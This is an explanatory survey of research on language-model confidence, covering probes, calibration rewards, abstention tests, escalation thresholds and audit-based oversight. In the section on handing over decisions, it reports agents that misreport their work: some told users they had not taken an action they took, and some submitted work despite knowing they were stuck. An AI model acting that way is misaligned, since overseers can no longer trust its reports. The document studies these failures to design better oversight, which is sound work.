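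Probes can also predict whether an agent will succeed at its task. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested three coding models on command-line, database and Python tasks of up to ten turns. A probe on the activations at each action predicted success better than token probabilities in all nine combinations of model and task, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 compared with 0.45 to 0.70. However, these tasks are much shorter than the software problems on which Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers did barely better than chance, and each probe was trained on the same kind of task it was tested on.

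### A circuit that raises confidence

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looks for the parts of a model that produce high stated confidence. The researchers had three-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. When a model was confident in a wrong answer, they replaced that answer in the conversation with the correct one and traced which parts of the network accounted for the change in confidence.

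A small circuit, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of the models' preference for high numbers over low ones. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of that preference. The most important components were largely the same for all three question sets.

This circuit evidently raises confidence in whatever the model itself answered, whether or not it is true. In a control test, the researchers replaced Qwen's wrong answers with either the correct answer or another wrong one. For example, where Qwen had wrongly answered that a man was an architect, they substituted "politician", which was correct, or "priest", which was not. Across many such questions, the measure of the model's preference for high confidence fell by 8.5 points with correct replacements and 7.7 with wrong ones.

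Turning the circuit down should therefore lower confidence in both right and wrong answers. Steering against it improved calibration, reducing ECE by 33% to 97% at the best strength for each model and question set. But for Llama on PopQA, a set of factual questions, increasing the strength from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 and raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. By Murphy's formula, a worse Brier score with better calibration means that resolution fell, so the best-calibrated setting was almost certainly worse at filtering out wrong answers.

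### What recalibration can do

Ordinary recalibration achieves the same improvement without touching the model. Platt scaling, a standard method, uses graded answers to fit two numbers, *a* and *b*, and replaces each score *s* with

new score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*)).

The table shows ECE without correction, with the best steering strength, and with Platt scaling fitted on half the answers and tested on the other half. NQOpen consists of questions people typed into Google.

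| Model and questions | Before | Steering | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Platt scaling outperformed steering in every case. Zhao and colleagues say they weren't trying to beat Platt scaling, and they present the steering results as further evidence that the circuit causes overconfidence.

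Like any rescaling, Platt scaling leaves the ranking unchanged. With *a* = 3 and *b* = −2, scores of 95%, 80% and 60% become 70%, 60% and 45%. If the model reports whole percentages, a threshold of 70% on the new scores accepts the same answers as a threshold of 95% on the original scores. Keeping the threshold at 95% after recalibration has the same effect as raising it on the original scores.

Recalibration is still worthwhile when an operator wants to set the threshold from the costs of errors and reviews, because that calculation needs accurate probabilities. It can also improve the ranking of answers pooled from several tasks if the operator recalibrates each task separately, since scores then fall most on the tasks where the model is most overconfident.

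### Errors without doubt

Some errors show no sign of doubt in the output, even when the model can answer the question. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts. They then put a short passage before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model now answered incorrectly. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the next most likely token, and semantic entropy. Even with the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, 10% to 40% of the errors counted as certain.

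Many of these errors recurred with a second passage, about two students taking a test, so they weren't random. For Llama 3.1 on one question set, 27% of the high-certainty errors made with either passage occurred with both, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen errors.

The passage about the students contained typos and encouraged guessing, which could have caused the errors. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 56 ordinary prompts, and 9% to 43% of the errors were still made with certainty. Even an instruction to be accurate can cause an error. Llama 3.1 normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses.

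These errors are a minority. With ordinary prompts, Llama missed about 5% (roughly 800) of the 15,829 TriviaQA questions it could answer. It failed all six attempts at another 7,356 questions, and the study doesn't report how certain the model was about those.

Activations still carried some information about the errors the model made with certainty. Linear probes were best at catching these errors, followed by filters based on output certainty, while prompts that told the model to reflect did worst. Increasing the share of these errors in the probe's training data helped a little more, but the probe still missed some.

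### When repeated answers agree

Filters based on semantic entropy have the same limit as the agreement scores in the radiology study. An error that the model repeats every time has zero entropy, and so does a correct answer that it repeats every time, so no threshold can separate them. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 60 of those 400 are wrong. The strictest filter still accepts all 400, so 15% of the answers it accepts are wrong. An operator who needs an error rate of 5% can't reach it by tightening the threshold.

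Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found such a floor in practice. They tested four models with three to eight billion parameters on general and medical questions. On biomedical questions, entropy-based filters couldn't bring Ministral 8B's error rate on accepted answers down to 15% without rejecting almost all of its answers.

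Their remedy is to combine entropy with a linear probe that predicts correctness. For Qwen3 on trivia, many right and wrong answers had zero entropy but different probe scores, and combining the two signals raised AUROC from 0.84 to 0.91. Such improvements were not consistent for semantic entropy, although the paper describes them that way. Adding the probe to semantic entropy raised AUROC in five of the twelve combinations of model and question set and lowered it in seven, once from 0.77 to 0.63. Adding it to plain token probability raised AUROC in ten of the twelve. Each test used about 150 questions, so some of these differences are probably noise, but an operator can't assume that combining two signals will work better than using one.

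### A reward for accurate confidence

Instead of reading a hidden signal, developers can train the model to state a better number. This requires a reward that is highest, on average, when the model states its true chance of being right. Let *Y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *c* be the stated confidence. Consider the reward 1 − (*c* − *Y*)². If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is

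*p* × (1 − (1 − *c*)²) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*²) = 1 − (*c*² − 2*pc* + *p*).

Since *c*² − 2*pc* + *p* equals (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), this is

expected reward = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)².

The stated confidence appears only in the last term, which is zero when *c* = *p* and lowers the reward otherwise. With a true chance of 70%, stating 70% earns 0.79 on average, stating 50% earns 0.75 and stating 100% earns 0.70. A reward that is highest on average when the stated confidence matches the true chance is called a proper scoring rule. Leng and colleagues' adjusted reward did not have this property.

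On its own, though, this reward has a loophole. A model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence and collect the full reward of 1. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by rewarding correctness as well:

reward = *Y* − (*c* − *Y*)².

With *c* = *p*, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This grows with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

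The logarithmic score is also proper, but it doesn't work here because its penalty has no limit. If the best available answer has a 30% chance of being right, giving it with 30% confidence would earn 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 = −0.31 on average. A nonsense answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, so training would favor nonsense on hard questions.

### Results on question answering

Damani and colleagues used their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. They trained a comparison model with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a right answer was rewarded with 1 and a wrong one with 0.

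The table compares RLCR with several signals from the comparison model, first on HotpotQA and then averaged over six question sets that neither model had trained on.

| Signal | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, new sets | AUROC, new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ordinary training | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Token probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
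| Separate classifier model | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Stated confidence, RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with RLCR was almost as accurate on HotpotQA as the model with ordinary training (62.1% compared with 63.0%). The model with ordinary training was wrong 37% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, so it must have stated nearly 100% confidence in almost every answer.

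Most of the fall in ECE came from learning a realistic average confidence. RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.24 that a model would have scored by stating 62% for every answer. Token probability ranked the answers a little better than RLCR did.

The results on new question sets are more impressive. Calibration got much worse there, but the ranking hardly changed, while every other informative signal ranked less well. For a filter, preserving the ranking matters more, since calibration is easier to fix. The AUROC was 0.68, though, which is still weak, and Damani and colleagues don't report how many confident errors remain. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model states about its reasoning.

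### Training agents on outcomes

An agent's operator needs to know whether the whole task will succeed, which may not depend on whether the current step looks right. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent to state the probability of the task succeeding at every step. After each attempt ended, every stated probability *c* received a reward of 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *Y* was 1 if the attempt had succeeded and 0 if it had failed.

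In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 across four versions of the training. Again, much of the improvement came from learning the average success rate. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Stating 5.7% at every step would give a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

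The ranking is harder to measure because failed attempts ran much longer than successful ones. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but they contained far fewer than 20% of the steps. A late step is therefore likely to belong to a failure, so a confidence score that simply falls with time will look informative. In tests on recorded runs, Hathidara compared the agent's confidence with a predictor that used only the step number and output length.

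| Environment | AUROC before training | After training | Step number and length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The simple predictor beat the trained agent in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed the effect of step number and length, the agent's confidence still had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.81, so training had added some information.

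For the live ALFWorld agent, Hathidara avoided the problem by looking only at the first three steps, where AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the most confident tenth of these steps, the share from failed attempts fell from 51% to between 34% and 44%. A filter with the same coverage would therefore let through about 13% to 32% fewer steps from failed attempts.

This gain came from recognizing hard tasks. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, training brought no significant improvement in ALFWorld, and no version met the criterion fixed in advance. In TextWorld, attempts at the same task became easier to tell apart in the first few steps, but the effect disappeared over the full attempt. An operator could use such an agent's confidence to decide, before work starts, which tasks to give to a person, but would have little basis for stopping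 one bad run. The agent also remained overconfident at the very top of its confidence scale, where a strict threshold would be set.

### Teaching a model its own consistency

Sampling many answers takes a lot of compute, so it would help if a model could state in one reply what repeated sampling would reveal. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tested this with a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, using a method fixed in advance. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The study then trained it to state 95% confidence if all ten answers were right, 5% if none were, and values in between for mixed results.

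The planned version failed. To avoid training the model on wrong answers, it kept only questions whose most common answer was right. That removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, and the model learned to state 95% confidence almost every time. AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51, and accuracy fell from 57% to 50%.

In an unplanned follow-up, the study put the other 893 questions back, and AUROC rose to 0.77 on new trivia questions. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence values stayed at 0.50, so the gain depended on matching confidence to the right questions.

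The published figures allow a count of confident errors on 1,000 test questions, with a threshold of 95%.

| | Original model | After the follow-up training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 572 | 497 |
| Coverage | 98% | 50% |
| Confident errors | At least 405 | 114 |
| Accepted error rate | At least 41% | 23% |
| Escape rate | At least 95% | 23% |

The trained model let through at least 70% fewer confident errors. But half of the answers now went to review, and the model got 75 more questions wrong. It also gave nearly every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Recalibration would change the 95% to about 77%, but no threshold could bring the error rate among accepted answers much below 23%.

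The method depends more on graded data than its name suggests. Its training values counted right answers rather than matching ones, so they required an answer key. The study reports an AUROC of 0.999 for this count, but an operator couldn't use it on new questions whose answers aren't known. A linear probe on the original model also needs graded answers for training, and it reached an AUROC of 0.84 without changing the model's answers.

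### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

Real work rarely matches the training questions, so a fix that only works on familiar material is much less useful. Gemma's AUROC on MMLU rose from 0.54 to 0.62 after the follow-up training, about a third of the gain on trivia. RLCR generalized much better to unfamiliar material, although it started from a larger model and had ten times as many training questions.

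Probes have given mixed results. In *HACK*, a probe trained with one style of prompt lost less than five points when tested with another, but on questions from the same set. The probe in Damani and colleagues' study was poor even on HotpotQA. Alves and Vermeersch's classifier became less reliable on unfamiliar question sets. An operator who installs a probe should therefore expect to grade new answers whenever the work changes, as with any other threshold.

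None of these studies repaired a model with more than 14 billion parameters. The repairs that change how answers are ranked by confidence also require access to the model's activations or weights. Customers of closed models can recalibrate stated confidence themselves, but a better ranking would have to come from the provider or a separate check.

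## Does a model hand over a decision when it has doubts?

A better confidence score improves oversight only if low confidence leads to a review. An agent that decides when to stop and ask can recognize that it is unsure and go ahead anyway.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, found cases where agents had doubts but didn't hand over the decision. They removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each of 300 software and database tasks, and gave the agents a tool for asking a person about them. With full information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask for the missing details, it solved 39%. In 45% of the failures that the study classed as alignment failures, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. GPT-5.4 dropped from 86% to 17%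 for a different reason. It rarely noticed that anything was missing.

Agents also carry on after a warning. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models tasks that they should have refused or asked about. When the problem emerged only during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the warning sign. In 115 runs, about 2.6% of the total, the agent took the action and then told the user it had not.

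### A penalty for wrong answers

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, measured the gap between doubt and action with a test called RiskEval. The prompt says that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and "ABSTAIN" earns 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × λ on average. This is above 0 only when *p* is above

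threshold = λ ÷ (1 + λ).

(It is the cost-based threshold again, because abstaining gives up 1 point compared with a right answer and an error gives up 1 + λ.)

With λ = 10, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. A model that is 80% sure should abstain, because answering would earn 0.8 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 points on average. If it is 95% sure, it should answer, because that would earn 0.95 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 points on average.

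The study covered ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2. They answered the hard science questions of GPQA Diamond and samples of 128 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8K. The penalty went as high as 100 points, which puts the threshold at 99%. The prompt stated the penalty but not the threshold.

Stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, as it should, since a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But the abstention rate hardly changed either, and the models kept answering most of the hard questions even when the penalty made abstaining a much better choice.

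The prompt may have contributed to this, because it also told the models to give their best answer. But a second version that told them to use their confidence to decide, and to abstain if it was too low, made almost no difference.

### What an outside rule recovers

Wang and colleagues also calculated what each model would have scored if software had applied the threshold to its stated confidence. They divided all scores by 1 + λ to make them comparable across penalties. At a penalty of 10, a wrong answer counts as −0.91 and a right one as +0.09. The table gives average scores on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more.

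| Model | Average stated confidence | Score, model's own choice | Score, outside rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | −0.79 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| Average of all ten models | 80% | −0.73 | −0.19 |

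The rule cut the average loss by about three quarters, but all ten models still scored below zero, so an operator would have done better to discard every answer. The rule worked best for GPT-5 nano, mainly because that model's stated confidence was seldom high enough to pass.

On GPQA Diamond, the rule brought most models' scores close to zero at high penalties, with GPT-5 mini's rising from −0.18 to 0.01. On the easy math problems of GSM8K, there was little lost score to recover, and the rule slightly lowered GPT-5 nano's score across all penalties, from 0.434 to 0.425. That model was right far more often than its average stated confidence of 81% implied, so the rule discarded correct answers.

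### The arithmetic isn't the obstacle

Models can recognize a bad bet when they don't also have to answer a question. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always the best choice. The models refused only 6% to 42% of GPQA questions. When the researchers offered the same payoffs for a blind pick among four options, with no question to answer, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time.

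When a wrong answer lost eight points, using separate calls for the answer, the confidence and the decision raised the average GPQA score from −3.47 with a single prompt to −1.31. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt barely changed the score (−3.43). All of these scores are below the 0 for refusing every question, and splitting the work lowered scores slightly when the scoring favored guessing.

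Low confidence doesn't reliably lead to more careful work either. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) reports that higher confidence usually goes with higher accuracy, but none of the tested models consistently reasoned for longer when its confidence was low.

### Hidden thresholds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied decisions closer to office work. In their main tests, eight models had to predict recorded human decisions or judgments: whether guests kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether raters found a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred.

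Each test had two turns. The model first made its prediction, usually with a hint such as "when the applicant has a credit score above 700, 91% of applications were approved". It then saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. The researchers varied the accuracy in the hint to see how accurate a prediction had to be before the model would act.

They fitted a line to each model's escalation rates to find the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. This implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. It was above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, so according to the fitted line, they would escalate most predictions even when those were certain to be right. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold.

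The researchers removed the hint to estimate how accurate each model judged itself to be. If a model escalates 30% of cases both without a hint and with a hint that gives an accuracy of 85%, its implied self-estimate is 85%. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97% across models, while average actual accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. The self-estimates were too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. The method is indirect because the researchers didn't ask the models for a number, and several of the escalation curves were uneven enough to make the conversion rough.

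GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy were correct only on average. The model underestimated its accuracy most on loans and overestimated it most on toxic comments. A company that relied on the average would get unnecessary questions about loans, while some moderation errors would never reach a person.

### Instructions, reasoning and fine-tuning

The same study tried to correct the thresholds by telling models that a wrong decision was four times as bad as an escalation, which makes 75% the best threshold. It then counted how often they made the choice this threshold implies.

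| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62% | 65% |
| Costs stated | 64% | 76% |
| More reasoning | 62% | 73% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 79% | 87% |

Telling Qwen the costs helped little unless it could also reason at length. The combination helped both models substantially, although the reasoning runs used only 50 scenarios per condition.

Fine-tuning looked far better. The researchers trained Qwen on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and escalate if the result was above 1. The trained model chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases, including film choices, which were not in its training data.

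That success depended on the accuracy figure in the prompt. Without it, the model made up a figure, typically between 75% and 85%, and still did the calculation correctly. Its score fell to about 84%, and most of its correct decisions came at extreme cost ratios, where any plausible figure gives the right decision. When errors were four times as costly as escalations, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. Training had taught it the rule but not how to judge its own accuracy. An operator who already has a reliable accuracy figure for each case can use ordinary software to make the comparison.

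### Rewards for "I don't know"

In RiskEval, models could avoid a loss by abstaining but gained nothing else. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether offering a reward for abstaining in the prompt would work better. The prompt offers 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only above 70% confidence. It also asks the model to state its confidence and lists five principles about truthfulness, humility and evidence. The points appear only in the prompt and aren't used to train the model.

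After each "I don't know", the researchers made the model give its best guess to see whether the withheld answer would have been wrong. They compared the model's own choices about whether to answer with those made by an external threshold on its stated confidence, set to accept the same share of answers. The table shows the results on PopQA.

| Model | Coverage | Escape rate, own choice | Escape rate, outside threshold | Accepted error rate, own choice | Accepted error rate, outside threshold |
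|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 36% | 34% | 36% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 50% | 52% | 32% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 32% | 36% | 52% | 57% |

Here an outside threshold on stated confidence worked slightly better than the model's own choice for GPT-5 mini and worse for the other two models. So with a suitable prompt, a model's own choice can match such a threshold. Neither method was good enough to rely on, because about a third or more of the accepted answers were wrong.

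The reward did make GPT-5 mini abstain more. When Zong and colleagues removed the payoffs from the prompt, the share of questions it answered rose from 56% to 76%. But the model didn't weigh the payoffs sensibly. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100 lifts the best confidence threshold for answering to 99.4%, yet the share of errors it withheld stayed at about 47%. Raising the reward for "I don't know" to 40 points makes abstaining the best choice on every question, but GPT-5 mini withheld only 78% of its errors and still gave 68% of its right answers.

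Simply permitting models to say "I don't know" had even less predictable effects. With that instruction alone, Gemini answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 0.2%.

### When confidence does drive the decision

Confidence can still influence what models do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) recorded four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. In GPT-4o, confidence predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did. They also steered the activations of Gemma 3 27B towards higher or lower confidence, which moved its abstention rate between 7% and 67%. This is good evidence that confidence causes the decision to abstain.

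A model's confidence is only loosely connected to whether it abstains. GPT-4o was told to abstain when its confidence was below a given threshold. With the threshold at 46%, it still abstained about half the time when it was 80% confident. With the same prompt, Gemma almost never abstained until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tested 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and 13 of them made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%, so its behavior depended heavily on the wording.

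When GPT-4o was free to abstain, it also chose poorly which questions to skip. It abstained on 57% of them, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69%, compared with 64% when it had to answer everything. Its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate sample, so applying an external threshold to them, set to leave the same share of questions answered, should have given much higher accuracy. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-4o because the prompt falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option.

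An outside threshold can therefore be much better than the model's own choice when errors are heavily penalized, or no better when the prompt is carefully designed. Its most dependable advantage is that the operator controls it. If the penalty for an error becomes ten times as large, the operator can raise the threshold from 91% to 99% and the software will apply it, whereas the models tested in RiskEval barely reacted to such a change.

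### Errors the model is sure of

Neither method catches an error the model is sure of, because both depend on the model's doubt. Such errors can be common. In RiskEval, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.46 under the outside rule. Since a wrong answer lowers the normalized score by at most 1, at least 46% of all its responses were wrong answers that passed.

Abstention might catch such errors if it drew on separate knowledge of which answers are wrong. Kumaran and colleagues looked for this in Gemma's activations. After they accounted for stated confidence and token probability, the remaining information about correctness in the activations did not predict abstention (AUROC 0.51). *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) goes further and argues that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready a model is to commit to its answer. If so, a model's willingness to act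 can't serve as a check on its stated confidence, because the two will usually be wrong together.

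## How should oversight be designed if confident errors are expected?

To catch errors that a model is confident about, an operator has to select some outputs for checking without relying on the model's reported uncertainty. The operator could select outputs at random, or because they failed a test, were flagged by a second model, or affect a high-stakes decision.

### Random audits of accepted outputs

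In a random audit, a person grades a random sample of the outputs that passed the confidence threshold. Each of these outputs has the same chance of being selected, so confident errors should appear in the sample about as often as they do among all accepted outputs.

Suppose the audit covers *n* outputs and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that 95% statistical confidence still allows is the one that makes this chance 5%:

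(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small error rates, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*. If 300 graded outputs contain no errors, the error rate is bounded below about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 graded outputs with no errors. If three of those 3,000 are wrong, the bound rises to about 0.26%.

The required sample size hardly depends on the total volume, so large systems need to audit only a small fraction of their requests. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses this fact to catch companies that don't run a customer's requests on the model they promised. Weaker checks require larger samples. In the paper's example, a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check detects only 1% of the cheating, so each audited request has a 0.1% chance of exposing it, and a 95% chance of detection takes about 3,000 requests. Similarly, if human auditors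 notice only half of the errors and find none in a sample of *n* outputs, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 6 ÷ *n* instead of 3 ÷ *n*.

An audit of 5% of accepted outputs catches only about 5% of the confident errors. It is mainly useful for estimating how many remain, though it sometimes also reveals a pattern. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), an audit found 510 answers from a Qwen model that had an average confidence of 0.92, but only about 1% were right. Nearly all were about 1,024 tokens long, probably because they had hit a length limit, so a simple rule on length could identify such answers almost perfectly.

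Audit results can also adjust the threshold automatically. In a method by Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, a person reviews everything below the threshold and a random share γ of everything above it. The operator chooses a target escape rate α and a step size η. The threshold then moves whenever a reviewer finds an error:

- after an error above the threshold, it rises by η × (1 − γ − α) ÷ γ
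- after an error below the threshold, it falls by η × α.

With a target of 10%, spot checks of 5% and a step size of 0.01, an error above the threshold raises the threshold by 0.17, and an error below lowers it by 0.001. The upward step is so large because each error found in a spot check represents about 19 others that nobody saw.

Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected escape rate differs from the target by at most (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of errors. In this example, 1/η + 1/γ is 120, so the bound is 1.2 percentage points after 10,000 expected errors and 12 points after 1,000. After only 100, the bound exceeds 100 percentage points and guarantees nothing, so the method suits systems that make many errors. The method also assumes that reviewers are always right.

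The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated or meaningless, but bad scores mean that more outputs must be reviewed. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, an escape rate of 10% requires reviewing about 90% of outputs.

AI judges can reduce the number of human grades an audit needs without the audit's validity depending on them. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines AI judges' ratings with randomly chosen human audits. Its statistical guarantees held when the correlation between the judges' errors rose from about 0.16 to 0.82, because the guarantees depend on the random selection, not on the judges' accuracy.

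### Setting the threshold on local labels

No single threshold suits every task, so an operator needs graded examples from the actual work to set one. Allowing for chance in a small sample is the difficult part.

Li and colleagues tested two rules for a cascade in which the decision-only model JEV passes uncertain cases to GPT-6 Astra. On each graded example, let *d* be −1 if the cascade is wrong and GPT-6 Astra alone is right, 1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. The simple rule chooses the lowest threshold at which the average *d* is at least −0.02, a loss of no more than two points. The cautious rule requires this of a lower confidence bound,

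average *d* − 1.645 × *s* ÷ √*n* ≥ −0.02,

where *s* is the standard deviation of *d* and *n* is the number of examples. On 100 examples from one task, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points and passed the simple rule. The lower bound was a loss of 4.3 points, so the cautious rule chose 0.95, where the cascade lost nothing.

In 2,000 simulated draws of graded examples, the simple rule chose a threshold that lost more than two points on the remaining cases 40% to 50% of the time, and using more examples didn't help. With about 100 examples, the cautious rule reduced that rate to about 5%, and setting separate thresholds for the two benchmarks reduced it to 0.6%. Pooling the benchmarks is risky because the easier task can dominate the sample. When Li and colleagues used the simple rule with GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, only 32 of the 96 examples came from JudgeBench, and the chosen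 threshold of 0.7 lost 4.8 points on new JudgeBench pairs.

They then ran the cautious rule live on 570 new pairs from two tasks that JEV finds hard. The rule set thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, which escalated 74% of the pairs, including 93% of those JEV got wrong. The cascade was right on 90.2% of pairs, compared with 76.1% for JEV alone. It matched the accuracy of GPT-6 Astra alone and cost about a quarter less.

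The rule measures loss against the stronger judge, not the truth, so it doesn't count errors that both judges make. About 10 of the 147 accepted verdicts were wrong. Since the cascade and GPT-6 Astra had equal accuracy overall, GPT-6 Astra must have been wrong on about as many of those 147 pairs, and a stricter threshold would not have improved accuracy.

### What statistical guarantees assume

A confidence threshold can come with a statistical guarantee that limits how often an AI judge disagrees with people. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) start with a very strict threshold and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the graded examples that meet it. From this count they compute an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. They lower the threshold step by step and stop before the bound exceeds the chosen limit. For a limit of 10% with 90% statistical confidence,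 at most 14 of 200 examples that meet the threshold (7%) may be disagreements.

The cascade met its target of 90% agreement in 90.8% of 1,000 runs on pairs of summaries, and it accepted 56% of cases. A threshold of 0.9 on GPT-4's own probabilities would have met the target in 42% of runs.

The guarantee requires several things to be true:

- The graded examples come from the same source as future cases.
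- Agreement with the majority of human raters is what the operator wants, even where the majority is wrong.
- Disagreement becomes more common as confidence falls, at least roughly.

Even then, about one calibration in ten may miss the target, because the guarantee holds with 90% confidence. The guarantee limits the error rate among accepted outputs, but it doesn't measure what share of all errors is accepted or how harmful those errors are.

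New kinds of cases are the main threat. Jung and colleagues tested a fairly mild change, calibrating on replies from some chatbots and testing on replies from others, and the target still held in more than 90% of runs. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested small open models on harsher changes, such as new subject areas and option lists without the right answer. With a 10% limit on accepted errors, thresholds on the model's highest probability exceeded the limit in 5 to 15 of 27 tests, while a learned score that combined several signals exceeded it in 3 to 5. Saeed and colleagues note that no guarantee is possible for changes the calibration data didn't include.

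The mix of cases can also change while each type stays the same. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a single overall guarantee failed in 31% to 39% of trials when the mix shifted towards harder questions, while separate thresholds for each group stayed at or near the limit. But in another test, setting separate thresholds by subject and difficulty reduced coverage from 85% to 48%.

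### A second model as checker

A second model can check accepted outputs cheaply and without fatigue, but it helps only if it is right where the first model is wrong.

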